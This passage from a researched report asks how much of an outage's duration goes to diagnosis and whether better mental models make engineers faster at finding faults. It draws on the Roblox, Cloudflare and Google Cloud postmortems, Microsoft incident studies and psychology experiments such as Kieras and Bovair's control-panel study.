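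If the responder starts with the most likely cause and works down the list, she has a 0.6 chance of finishing in 10 minutes, a 0.2 chance of finishing in 20, and a 0.1 chance each of finishing in 30 or 40. The average is (0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 20) + (0.1 × 30) + (0.1 × 40) = 17 minutes. If she picks the order at random, the true cause is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so the average is 25 minutes. If her ranking is exactly backwards, the average is 33 minutes.

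An accurate ranking therefore saves eight minutes compared with no ranking, and a reversed one adds eight. This means a wrong model can be worse than none, even if the engineer knows the service well and feels sure of her judgement. With the reversed ranking, she would find the fault sooner by checking the causes in random order.

Knowledge of the system can also make checks faster. Suppose the engineer knows of a graph that shows in two minutes whether the disk is full. To minimise the average time, she should divide each cause's probability by the time needed to check it and start with the highest result. The result is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 for the disk and 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06 for the release, so she should check the disk first, although the release is three times as likely to be at fault. The average falls to 13 minutes. It would be 13.8 minutes if she still began with the release, so most of the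 reduction comes from knowing about the graph rather than from changing the order.

If the true cause is not on the list, all four ten-minute checks will fail, in whatever order they are run. An engineer who is certain that the list is complete has no reason to look beyond it until those 40 minutes have passed. Suppose instead that she allows a 10% chance that the cause is something else, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. That chance rises to about 22% after the first check fails, 36% after the second and 53% after the third. An unlisted cause is then more likely than the one remaining on the list, so she has good reason to widen the search before the last check.

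Real checks are less reliable than in this example. If the engineer wrongly rules out the release first, she will spend another 30 minutes on the other three causes before she has any reason to return to it. The example also assumes that the checks don't change the system and that one person does them one at a time. Four engineers could check the four causes at the same time and have the answer in ten minutes, whatever the ranking. So a larger team can partly make up for a poor model, if its members can divide the work without interfering with one another.

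### Hunches and fatigue

Starr and Storey found that developers rely on "experiential intuition", a sense of where to look that comes from comparing the present problem with earlier ones. It draws on familiarity with the particular code and on general experience of how software breaks. When a problem appeared after a deployment, one developer went straight to the database connection while a colleague turned to the logs. The developer had found that connection hard to set up and still felt unsure about it. Knowing which part of the system they understood least helped them find the problem immediately.

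The same comparison with past problems can mislead. Another developer said they often solved the wrong problem because the one they faced looked like a familiar one. Several of the developers tried to guard against this by questioning their assumptions, including that a part of the system was working as usual.

According to Starr and Storey's theory, confused developers think of things to try, then make small changes and watch how the software responds. One developer counted a failed attempt as progress if it ruled something out. Another advised changing only one thing at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which change had the effect. Responders often break this rule in an outage, when several people may be trying to restore service at once.

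Starr and Storey cite earlier research by Vessey, who found that expert programmers often started without any hypothesis about the cause. They worked out how the program should behave and noticed where it behaved differently. The engineer in the invented example could do the same by looking over the service before naming any causes, which might keep her from relying on an incomplete list of possible causes. She would still need an accurate model of how the service normally works.

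Developers who stay confused for a long time get tired and miss things. One described being certain about what a piece of code did and being wrong. The same developer had "blinders on" by the Thursday afternoon of a week spent on one problem, and found it helpful when a calm colleague joined in. Others recommended taking a break, and some had found the crucial idea in the shower or on the way to lunch. During an outage, a responder can take a break only if someone else can take over.

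Starr and Storey relied on developers' memories of their own thinking. They did not watch anyone troubleshoot or measure how long it took. Many of the accounts concern bugs that developers ran into while writing code, with no customers waiting, so the theory may be a better description of how a responder thinks than of how an outage unfolds. The 27 developers had a combined 570 years of experience, and novices' hunches may be less useful.

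### When each responder knows a different part

Companies divide large systems into components so that an engineer needs to understand only their own component and its connections to a few others. In his blog essay *The demon of the gaps*, Hochstein argues that this division hinders responders in the hardest incidents, when the failure comes from an unexpected interaction between components. They then have to piece together an explanation from what each of them knows. In the backup incident that Grayson charted, for example, one engineer could see that the connection was full, and another remembered a possible reason.

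In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire (2020) describes three years of research on teams responding to outages. In one case, users of an online service started to report errors at 9:22 one morning. Within a minute or so, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In less than seven minutes they had proposed eight possible causes and had investigated and ruled out five of them, which one engineer could hardly have done alone.

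After ten minutes the group had grown to ten people. They had also asked three other services' support teams for help and contacted a channel of 4,700 users. All of this took attention away from the fault. To bring in one more person, a responder has to work out what skill is missing, find someone available who has it, reach them, wait for an answer, brief them, and give them access to the right tools. These tasks are trivial on an ordinary day, but in a fast-moving incident they can overload responders who are already busy. Maguire calls this effort the cost of coordination.

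Companies often appoint an incident commander to limit the effort responders spend on coordination. Maguire warns that the commander can become a bottleneck, because one person must follow the technical details closely enough to anticipate what is needed while also directing everyone else. When an incident develops quickly, responders may have to wait for decisions from a commander who has fallen behind.

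Responders often move to a private chat with a few colleagues, where they can think without interruption. Maguire considers this a sensible response to coordination that has become too much work, although postmortems tend to treat it as a breach of procedure. But the people left in the main channel lose track of the investigation. One of them may know the missing piece of the explanation, or may spend time on a cause that the smaller group has already ruled out. Newcomers have a similar problem when they must scroll through a long list of messages to find out which explanations are still being considered.

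Maguire did not calculate how many minutes coordination added to these outages, so we can't tell from her work when coordinating with an extra responder takes more time than their help saves. Her work does suggest that recovery could be slow even when a company's employees together understand the whole failure, if they don't know whom to ask or can't follow what the others have found.

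## How much of an outage is spent working out what is wrong?

Finding the cause of the 2014 Etsy outage took roughly half the time until the sidebar returned. One outage can't show whether that proportion is typical. Two studies of Microsoft's incident records cover far more cases and show what delayed responders, but neither timed diagnosis separately.

### What held up Microsoft's responders

In *How to Fight Production Incidents*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and video-meeting service. The sample was 152 incidents with complete postmortems, according to Satarin's (2023) summary. Code bugs caused 27% of the incidents and configuration mistakes another 12.5%. The rest had other causes, such as failures in services that Teams depended on, infrastructure problems or deployment errors.

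Responders ended only about a fifth of the incidents by correcting code or configuration. They rolled back a change in 22% and altered the infrastructure, such as by adding capacity or diverting traffic, in 21%. In the rest, someone outside the team fixed the problem, the responders improvised, or the problem went away on its own. Rollbacks were significantly faster than manual corrections. Responders who roll back a change can also leave part of the diagnosis until customers are no longer affected.

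Ghosh and colleagues also classified what delayed mitigation in each incident.

| What delayed mitigation | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% |
| Unclear | 27.6% |
| Poor documentation or procedures | 10.5% |
| Slow deployment of the remedy | 10.5% |
| Manual work | 9.2% |
| A complex cause | 7.2% |
| Dependence on an outside party | 7.2% |

A complex cause delayed about 11 of the 152 incidents. In about 46, responders identified the cause but then lost time to poor documentation, slow deployment or manual steps. So roughly four times as many incidents were delayed by carrying out a fix as by working out what was wrong.

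This is evidence against the idea that slow recovery is mainly a problem of understanding, but it has gaps. The researchers counted incidents rather than minutes, so a puzzle that took two days to solve counts as much as a deployment that ran twenty minutes late. They could not identify the cause of the delay in more than a quarter of cases. They also excluded about 35% of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete, and these may include some that nobody managed to explain. Poor documentation is also partly a problem of knowledge, since an engineer who already knew how to move traffic out of a failing region would not need written instructions.

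Some of the harm happened before anyone could start diagnosing the problem. Detection worked without failure in only 52% of the incidents. In another 17%, the team had no monitor for the problem or did not collect the measurements that would have revealed it. Bugs in code and failures in other services took the longest to detect. Time to mitigate starts at detection, so it excludes this delay.

Microsoft's generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, recovered from incidents more slowly than its other services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and reports that mitigation took an average of 1.12 "time units" for generative AI services and 0.65 for other services. Company policy kept the researchers from publishing actual durations, so only the ratio of these averages, about 1.7, can be interpreted.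 The paper also reports a ratio of 1.83, which does not match the averages.

One proposed explanation for why AI incidents took longer is that they needed slower remedies. Responders ended 54.7% of incidents in other services with an ad hoc fix, an improvised step that deals with the symptom, such as blocking a user whose requests overload the service. They did so in only 22.4% of incidents in the AI services, where they more often had to change code, configuration or infrastructure, which takes longer. However, AI incidents took longer within every type of remedy, so the different mix of remedies can explain only part of the gap.

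Monitoring of AI services was also less mature. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of AI incidents, against 13.7% of incidents in other services, and 11% of the monitors' alerts about AI services were false, against 3.8% for other services. An alert from a good monitor can shorten diagnosis considerably. In one example, the alert listed the errors counted, including one saying that an application's secret keys had expired, and linked to the troubleshooting guide. Incidents with a guide generally ended sooner, but teams tend to write guides for familiar problems, which may be easier to resolve anyway.

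The researchers' last explanation is that AI incidents are hard to diagnose. When a model produces nonsense, the cause may be a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer who is using the service incorrectly. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not measure how much time the difficulty of diagnosis added. Engineers may also have had less time to get to know the AI services, almost half of which were still in development or preview. The gap may have changed since February 2024.

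### Percentages and averages

Diagnosis is often said to take 40 to 60 percent of repair time. This report has not traced the source of that claim, and the two Microsoft studies cannot be used to test it because they do not divide the time to mitigate into phases.

Anyone who measured this proportion would have to choose between averaging it across incidents and dividing total diagnosis time by total outage time. Suppose a company has ten incidents. Nine last an hour each, including 12 minutes of diagnosis, and the tenth lasts 60 hours, including 48 hours of diagnosis. Diagnosis takes 20% of each short incident and 80% of the long one, so the average is 26%. But it takes 49.8 of the 69 hours of disruption, or 72%. The average is the better guide to the next incident a responder is likely to meet, while the 72% shows how much of the company's lost time is spent on diagnosis. Similarly, even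 if complex causes delayed only 7% of incidents at Teams, they could account for a large part of the total delay.

Companies often track their mean time to recovery (MTTR) to see whether they are getting better at handling incidents. Štěpán Davidovič argued in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report for Google, that this average is a poor guide to decisions because incident durations vary so much.

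Incident durations are heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a few very long ones. Benninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration* bases its model of them on one of the companies in Davidovič's report. The model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. Half of its incidents end within 70 minutes, but one in twenty lasts more than nine hours. The average is about 153 minutes, and nearly three-quarters of incidents are shorter than that. A few long outages can therefore change a company's average from one year to the next even if its engineers respond equally well.

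Davidovič tested the effect by simulation, using data from three companies. He repeatedly drew two groups of incident durations at random, shortened every duration in one group by 10%, and compared the averages. The shortened group still had the longer average in 38% of runs for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, according to a passage that Benninghoff (2024) quotes in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*. The third company had recorded by far the most incidents, and larger samples make chance differences smaller.

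Benninghoff then asked how many incidents a company would need to detect an improvement in recovery time. He replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values. With 100 incidents in each group, he detected a 10% improvement in about 8% of runs. To detect it reliably, he needed 4,000 in each group, or about 80 years of records for one company, since he treats 100 incidents as a year's worth. He detected a halving of recovery time in almost every run with 100 in each group.

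These results limit what a company can learn about its responders' mental models from its own records. If diagnosis took a fifth of every outage and better models halved that time, outages would become only 10% shorter, and the company would probably not notice. The effect of halving diagnosis time would be much easier to see if diagnosis took up most of every outage.

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, provides a larger sample, with nearly 10,000 public reports from close to 600 organisations by 2022. Its creator, Courtney Nash, found the same skew in the incidents' durations. In an announcement published by Silicon UK, she also said her team had found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. The database contains only incidents that companies chose to describe publicly, so it may not represent everyday ones.

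The VOID reports advise companies to stop using recovery times. Benninghoff thinks that is a mistake, because times can still reveal large differences, or small ones across many organisations. He seems right where mental models are concerned, since any claim about their effect on recovery speed needs some measure of time. But researchers would need an experiment or a very large sample to test such a claim, rather than the averages that companies normally report.

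The choice of start and end points also changes the figures, as it did in the invented shop. Google's notice about its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 said it lasted three hours, according to a summary on thenote.app (2025). Pingoru (2025), a website that tracks such notices, lists the same outage at 7 hours and 27 minutes. Some of Google's products recovered much later than others, so neither figure is simply wrong.

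Postmortems that include clock times avoid some of these problems, because readers can choose their own start and end points and see what responders were doing in between.

### Roblox: two days of searching

Roblox, an online game platform with about fifty million daily players, went down for three days at the end of October 2021. Its programs depended on a directory called Consul to find one another on the network. On the afternoon of 28 October, Consul became slow to record new information, and the median time to do so rose from less than 0.3 seconds to two seconds. As Consul got worse, programs lost contact with one another and the platform failed.

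Roblox's postmortem (2022) describes what the responders believed and tried, and gives times in Pacific time. Engineers from HashiCorp, which makes Consul, joined them early on.

| When | What the team thought or hoped | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October, from 13:37 | A faulty machine was slowing Consul | Replaced one machine | Consul stayed slow |
| 28 October, after 16:35 | Consul had too much traffic | Moved it to machines with twice as many processor cores | Still slow at 19:00 |
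| 29 October, 02:00 to 04:00 | An earlier saved state would be healthy | Reset Consul to that state | It slowed again when internal requests returned |
| 29 October, 04:00, to 30 October, 02:00 | Too many programs were reconnecting at once | Cut Consul's workload and restored it gradually | It worked at first, then slowed again |
| 30 October, 02:00 to 12:00 | The bigger machines had made things worse | Went back to smaller ones | No improvement |
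| 30 October, 12:00 to 15:51 | A new Consul feature was holding up the writes | Switched the feature off | Normal speed returned |

Testing these ideas took a long time, and a wrong theory delays recovery much more when a check takes most of a day. In the invented example in the previous section, a responder could check each possible cause in ten minutes. At Roblox, the team spent 22 hours on the theory that too many programs were reconnecting. Before the restart, they had to reduce the demands of a wide variety of programs, which took several hours, and the restart looked successful before it failed.

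The feature they finally switched off, called streaming, was supposed to make Consul more efficient. Roblox had used it on some programs for months. At 14:00 on 27 October, engineers had enabled it for the programs that route traffic and had increased the number of machines doing that work by half. Responders usually look first for recent changes like this, but the system had run well for nearly a day before the first symptoms, so the connection was not obvious. The team also lacked some measurements that would have helped, because their monitoring tools depended on Consul.

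Roblox's engineers were wrong about the hardware and the traffic, but they might not have been able to learn about the problem in Consul from anyone. Even HashiCorp, which makes Consul, had not discovered it. The company had tested streaming at a similar scale, but the problem appeared only when Consul had to handle a great many reads and writes at the same time. Under that load, the programs' updates competed for a single internal channel and blocked one another.

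A second fault remained after 15:51. Consul chooses one of its machines as leader, and some machines were still slow when they led. The team didn't know why, so they kept those machines from staying leader. HashiCorp's engineers found the cause over the following days. BoltDB, the program that stored Consul's log, also kept a list of the free space in its file. The list had grown to 7.8 megabytes, and BoltDB rewrote the whole list to disk each time it added a log entry of 16 kilobytes or less.

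Restoring the platform took about 25 more hours. The team spent four of them stabilizing Consul and nine rebuilding the caches that normally answer a billion requests a second. They then spent five hours restarting the other programs and almost seven letting players back in, roughly a tenth at a time.

The search for the cause took 50 hours and 14 minutes, from the first symptoms at 13:37 to the breakthrough at 15:51 two days later. That was two-thirds of the time until all players could return. It includes hours of mechanical work, such as replacing machines and changing settings, that the team did because of mistaken theories.

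The mistakes also slowed restoration. Roblox believes the reset on 29 October probably left behind incorrect scheduling data that caused trouble when the team rebuilt the caches. Engineers had to restart many programs they had shut down while troubleshooting. The team let players back slowly, partly because they were still unsure about the system. Part of the last 25 hours was therefore probably avoidable and due to the team's incomplete understanding of the system.

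### Cloudflare: a suspected attack

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a postmortem the same day, with times in UTC.

At 11:05, engineers had changed the permissions on a database. A program that queried the database every five minutes then began to receive duplicate entries. The program used the results to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection, which distinguishes automated visitors from people. The software that read the file could accept at most 200 entries. When the duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software crashed and the requests it was handling failed.

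Customers first saw errors at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline, although the opening of the postmortem gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They first concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, because it was returning errors. They tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. As in the Travis CI incident, the responders started where the symptoms appeared, but the source was elsewhere.

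Cloudflare's network also kept recovering and failing again, because the permission change was reaching the database gradually and each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query. Cloudflare calls this pattern very unusual for an internal error, and it made an attack seem more likely. The company had also recently faced a series of very large attacks. Then its status page, which ran on outside systems, went down by coincidence, and some of the engineers took this as evidence that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

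The engineers' general knowledge made the mistake easier. They had good reason to think that internal faults usually don't come and go like this, and that a page sharing no equipment with the network shouldn't fail along with it. They also needed to know two specific facts, that bot detection received a new file every few minutes and that a database change was affecting how a program built that file. The postmortem does not include how long the engineers held the attack theory, so outsiders can't tell how many minutes they lost to it.

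At 13:05, before they had found the cause, the engineers switched Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the failing software. The older version had the same fault but did less damage to those services, and the errors fell. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the bot-detection file had triggered the outage and were working on ways to replace it. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, tested an old one, and had installed it worldwide by 14:30. Most services then worked again.

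Counting from 11:28, diagnosis took 2 hours and 9 minutes and replacing the file took another 53 minutes. Diagnosis therefore accounted for about 71% of the time until most services returned. Some diagnosis may have continued until 14:24, however, because the timeline's entry for that time also includes identifying the bot-detection module as the source of the errors.

The last affected services recovered at 17:06. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and engineers had to restart other services that were in a bad state. If the outage ended at 17:06, the search took only 38% of it.

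### Google Cloud: a cause found within ten minutes

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 showed the opposite pattern. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata (2025) reproduced on its status page, describes a fault in Service Control. This program checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's limits.

Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a check to Service Control without code to handle missing values. Nobody noticed the flaw during the release because the new code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added to a database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

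Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. The developers of the new check had included an emergency off switch. It was ready to use about 25 minutes after the start and had reached every region within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first.

In some of the larger regions, recovery caused a new overload because the many restarting copies of Service Control all sent requests to the same database at once. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasingly long time before each retry, but Service Control did not. In Google's us-central1 region, engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some of the requests to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, so the search for the original cause took about 6% of the outage.

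Knowledge could still have helped after the first ten minutes, because engineers who expected the restarting programs to overload the database could have slowed the restarts from the beginning. Google's report does not say whether anyone foresaw the overload. Predicting it requires a mental model of how the system behaves during recovery, which an engineer could lack even while knowing exactly which line of code was at fault.

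Google's customers took much longer to find the cause. Their own services were failing, and they had to work out whether the fault was theirs. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page. A timeline by GitLab, a service for storing and testing code, records Google's explanation of the cause 71 minutes after that notice. Diagnosis therefore took one group of responders ten minutes and another about two hours.

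### What earlier knowledge could have saved

The table compares the three outages, starting from the first symptoms at Roblox and the first errors at the other two.

| Outage | Until responders knew what to change | From then until recovery | Share spent on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox, until all players could return | 50 h 14 min | 24 h 54 min | 67% |
| Cloudflare, until most services returned | 2 h 9 min | 53 min | 71% |
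| Cloudflare, until every service returned | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 29 min | 38% |
| Google Cloud, in us-central1 | 10 min | About 2 h 30 min | 6% |

None of these shares falls between 40 and 60 percent. These three famous outages show that a typical percentage would reveal little about any particular outage, though they can't refute a claim about repair times in general.

A perfect mental model could have saved more time than the last column shows. At Roblox, players were not affected until about three hours after engineers noticed that something was wrong. If the team had known about the streaming problem at 13:37, they might have switched the feature off in time to prevent most or all of the outage, including the day they later spent on restoration, though the second fault, in BoltDB, makes this uncertain. At Google, knowing about the overload in advance could have saved far more time than finding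 the cause ten minutes sooner.

In both the Cloudflare and Google outages, unexpected data spread quickly around the world and crashed a program that nearly every request had to pass through. Cloudflare's engineers took about thirteen times as long as Google's to find the cause. Cloudflare's symptoms came and went, and its failed status page suggested the wrong cause, while Google's Service Control kept crashing everywhere. Google's engineers may also have known their system better, but the incident report does not explain how they found the fault so quickly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of clearer evidence.

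## Does a more accurate mental model make people faster at finding faults?

Experimenters can give everyone the same fault and evidence and vary only what people know, which isn't possible when comparing Cloudflare's outage with Google's. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the 1970s, mostly with control panels, simulated vehicles and short programs rather than online services. People who understood the system usually did better. However, the kind of knowledge matters, because teaching technicians theory has often failed to make them good troubleshooters.

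Knowing a system's parts and how they affect one another is different from knowing how to search for a fault, which involves choosing the next test and drawing the right conclusion from its result. An engineer may have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, someone who can draw a correct diagram of the online shop may still check its programs in an inefficient order.

### Learning what is behind a control panel

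Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to operate an unfamiliar panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the participants were first told that the panel controlled a phaser, a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Their diagram showed power flowing from the ship to an energy booster, then into two accumulators that stored it, and from one of those to the phaser. They had to pass a quiz on this before going on. The other half, the rote group, learned nothing about the inside of the device.

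Everyone then practised the same ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for a faulty one. People who knew the model took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, and the rote group took 270. In tests on the same day and a week later, the model group performed procedures correctly 80% of the time and took about 17 seconds for each, compared with 67% and 20 seconds for the rote group. Some procedures contained unnecessary steps. After a week, the model group left these out in 48% of the cases where that was possible, and the rote group in 16%.

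However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, learning the model and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At three seconds saved per use, they would have had to run the procedures more than a hundred times to make up the difference, if speed were all that mattered. A company that only wants its staff to carry out a fixed routine may do better to teach them the routine. Kieras and Bovair give the example of the telephone, which almost anyone can use without knowing how the network operates.

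The model helped far more when nobody supplied the procedures. In a second experiment, ten people had to work out how to operate the device while thinking aloud. The five who knew the model needed an average of 7.4 actions on their first attempt, and the shortest sequence for the method they found was seven. Four of the five in the rote group needed an average of 26 actions to find a method that took five. They worked from left to right across the panel or tried every combination, and often pressed buttons that could do nothing at the current settings. Three people in the rote group suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

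Then parts of the device began to fail. At the first malfunction, the rote group tried an average of 46.6 actions and the model group 9.8. Over all eight malfunctions, the rote group averaged 23.1 actions and the model group 9.2. But the participants faced the same malfunctions again in later rounds, and by the third round the rote group needed 8.2 actions, about as many as the model group needed in its second round.

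So knowing how the device worked helped most when a fault was new, and people without that knowledge caught up through practice. If the same is true of outages, responders' mental models should save the most time in unfamiliar incidents, which have no troubleshooting guide, and much less in recurring ones.

People who knew the model did not always use it. In one malfunction in the first experiment, the lights showed that the booster and the main accumulator were working, but the phaser did not fire. The phaser had to be broken, so switching to the other accumulator could not help. About 80% of the model group tried it anyway, along with 90% of the rote group. They had practised several procedures in which switching accumulators was the right response, and this seems to have become a habit.

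The model group also decided that the device could not work, and gave up without pressing the firing button, much more often than the rote group did. Pressing it would have shown them that they were wrong. A responder who trusts a mental model too much can make the same mistake by skipping a quick test.

### Which part of the explanation helped?

The model group had received a diagram, some principles and an entertaining story, any of which might have helped. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes an experiment with 30 people that separated these influences. Some participants learned which control acted on which power path and others did not, and some in each group also received the *Star Trek* story. Those who received the story without the paths read a text of similar length about the phaser's imaginary physics, including matter-antimatter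 reactions and rings that stored energy, and had to pass a quiz on it.

The table shows the average number of actions they tried before arriving at the right result.

| | Not told which control acts on which path | Told which control acts on which path |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story | 24.3 | 6.3 |
| With the story | 17.7 | 6.3 |

Knowing the paths reduced the average number of actions from 21 to 6.3. The story made no difference to people who knew the paths. It may have helped the others a little, but with only five people in each of those groups, the difference could be due to chance.

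Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from just the diagram, entered as a list of statements, and general rules about how power flows. People therefore needed only fairly shallow knowledge of the device. They had to know what an accumulator was connected to and which control released its power, but not how it stored energy.

These results fit an explanation that Kieras and Bovair had already proposed, that knowledge of a device helps when it lets people infer what to do next. In the online shop, the first responder would have had something to change if they had known about the setting that controls how long the checkout waits, but knowing how the bank encrypts payments would not have suggested any action.

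General principles may still be useful to responders. The imaginary physics was easy to outperform because it had nothing to do with the controls. A principle that engineers can act on may be much more helpful. One example, relevant to Google's 2025 outage, is that many programs restarting together can overload a database they share.

### Controlling a system or watching it

People can also build a mental model of a system by operating it, without having it explained to them. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens asked students to detect sudden changes in how a cursor on a screen responded to its controls. There were eighteen students according to the method description and sixteen according to the abstract. Some used a hand control to make the cursor follow a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. The cursor's response changed about five times in each 150-second trial,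 and the students had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed. Those who steered the cursor themselves detected the changes sooner and more accurately.

On its own, this is weak evidence for a better mental model, because the students who steered could also feel the change through the hand control. But some of them switched to watching the autopilot after three days and, with only the screen to go by, still detected changes better than people who had begun by watching. Another group watched for all six days and gained nothing measurable from the first three. Students who moved from watching to steering had at most a small advantage on their first day of tests, which disappeared by the next. Steering apparently taught people much more than watching did about how the cursor ought to behave.

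*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of such research, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry that had the opposite result with professional pilots. Fifteen pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the ground, while the autopilot controlled all, part or none of the aircraft's movement. Pilots took longer to notice a failure in the part they were flying by hand, and these were the only failures they missed completely.

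In 1981, Rouse tried to reconcile the findings by suggesting that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, it just adds work. Gawron finds this plausible because the students had a simple task and the pilots a demanding one. But workload can't be the whole explanation. In research by Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron also describes, people had to steer and manage fuel while watching for engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they handled the engine task themselves and less than 40% when they monitored an automated system that handled it.

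Finding faults also depends on what people can see. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift slowly off course.

These experiments measured how soon people detected a failure, usually in seconds, not how soon they explained it. They suggest that an engineer who regularly deploys and restarts a service may have a better sense of its normal behaviour than one who only reads its dashboards. During an outage, the same engineer may be too busy with a rollback to notice a new symptom, which is a good reason for someone else to watch the graphs.

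### Tracing a program before changing it

For *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers as they enhanced a program that kept personnel records. Some worked systematically, following the data through the program to find out how its parts affected one another, and they made the change successfully. Others studied only the parts they thought they needed, and they failed because they did not learn how the parts interacted.

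It is hard to say how much of this difference came from the strategy. The researchers identified each programmer's strategy from the tapes rather than assigning it, so better programmers may have been more likely both to work systematically and to succeed for other reasons.

The programmers were also changing a working program rather than fixing an outage, so the experiment may reveal more about how incidents begin than about how responders end them. For example, the engineer who shortened the shop's wait to two seconds used the as-needed strategy. He understood the setting he was changing but had not traced its effects on the payment program.

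A responder can't simply adopt the systematic strategy during an outage, because nobody can trace all the data through a program with millions of lines, let alone through hundreds of programs that different teams maintain. Engineers who work on very large programs tend to switch between the two strategies depending on the task. So a responder's search strategy has to identify the few interactions worth tracing.

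### Theory without a search method

Teaching people how equipment works does not seem to be enough to make them good troubleshooters. Morris and Rouse reviewed the research on troubleshooting training in 1985 and questioned the value of teaching theory alone. In a 1977 study, Shepherd and colleagues trained people to diagnose failures of an industrial plant from its control panel. On failures they had not practised, trainees who had learned diagnostic rules did better than those who had learned only how the plant worked. A comparable rule for the online shop might be to start with the earliest program in the chain whose readings are abnormal.

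Someone can know a system well and still search it slowly. In an invented example, orders pass through a chain of sixteen programs, one of which is corrupting them. An engineer knows the chain perfectly and can check in ten minutes whether the orders leaving any program are corrupted. She starts at the beginning and checks the output of one program after another. If each program is equally likely to be at fault, she will need 8.4 checks on average, or about 84 minutes.

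She could instead begin by inspecting the orders as they leave the eighth program. If they are corrupted, the fault is in the first eight programs; otherwise, it is in the last eight. She will always find the fault in four inspections, or 40 minutes, if she halves the remaining programs each time. A colleague who knows this method but not the order of the programs can't use it, because he can't tell which half to rule out.

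The method also relies on problems spreading in one direction. In the Logstash incident, a struggling program at the end of the chain slowed down the server sending it messages. An engineer who assumed that problems only spread forward would have ruled out the half of the chain that contained the fault. Even with a search method that determines where to look first, engineers may therefore still need accurate knowledge of how the parts interact.

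*Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* describes Structured Troubleshooting, a training method developed by researchers in the Netherlands. It teaches technicians a general strategy that suits any equipment, together with a breakdown of their particular equipment into functions at several levels. A technician can then find out which main function has failed and look only at the smaller functions inside it. In an online shop, for example, a responder might first establish that customers can fill their baskets but can't pay, and then examine only the steps involved in paying.

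*Structured Troubleshooting* reports that, in the researchers' evaluation, technicians trained in this way solved twice as many malfunctions as traditionally trained technicians, and in less time. The traditional course could also be a third shorter without making its graduates worse at troubleshooting, so presumably some of what it taught had little to do with finding faults.

The technicians learned the breakdown into functions, which is itself a mental model, along with the search strategy, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone. The results therefore don't show that a search method can replace an understanding of the equipment. The new course was also more closely based on the technicians' actual work, which may have contributed to the improvement.

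Another study from the same field, *Training of systematic diagnosis*, suggests that strategy alone isn't enough. It describes novice naval technicians who struggled to recall relevant knowledge when thinking of causes or testing them, and who lost track of where they were in the diagnosis. The researchers then tried a computer system that gave guidance, but its support for strategy was not effective, possibly because the technicians had not yet mastered basic troubleshooting skills.

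People could probably operate the phaser panel so well without any lesson in how to search because there was so little to search. The panel had only a handful of controls and a diagram showed what each one did, so the model left little doubt about which action came next. Technicians working on larger equipment need a way to choose among dozens of possible tests, even if their diagram is correct. This would explain why knowledge of the device was enough in the laboratory but theory was not enough in technical training. It also implies that a search method should matter more as systems get larger, although none of these experiments varied the size of the system to test this.

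### From control panels to online services

None of the participants in these experiments was restoring an online service run by several teams. The results support the general idea that relevant knowledge speeds up fault-finding, but the percentages can't be applied to outages.

The phaser panel experiments compared people who had learned a correct model with people who had learned none. Nobody received a mostly correct but outdated model, which is what responders usually have. The experiments therefore don't measure how much a responder would gain by correcting the last few errors in a fairly good model, or lose by relying on a bad one. Kieras and Bovair do warn that someone who misunderstands a model may perform no better, or even worse, than someone without one.

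The panel was also small enough to fit in one diagram, and its design stayed the same throughout the experiment. A student could learn the whole model in 19 minutes. Engineers would need far longer to learn how hundreds of programs interact, and would have to keep learning as other teams changed them. Kieras and Bovair thought the model of a very complex system might itself be so complex that learning it would bring no advantage.

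However, knowledge could save much more time in an outage than it did in the laboratory. Flicking the wrong switch on the panel delayed a participant by a few seconds and did no harm. Roblox's responders spent 22 hours on a mistaken theory, and avoiding it would have saved more time than any improvement a student could make on the panel. But even if they had fully understood the fault, they would still have needed time to fill Roblox's caches, and the panel task involved no equivalent work.

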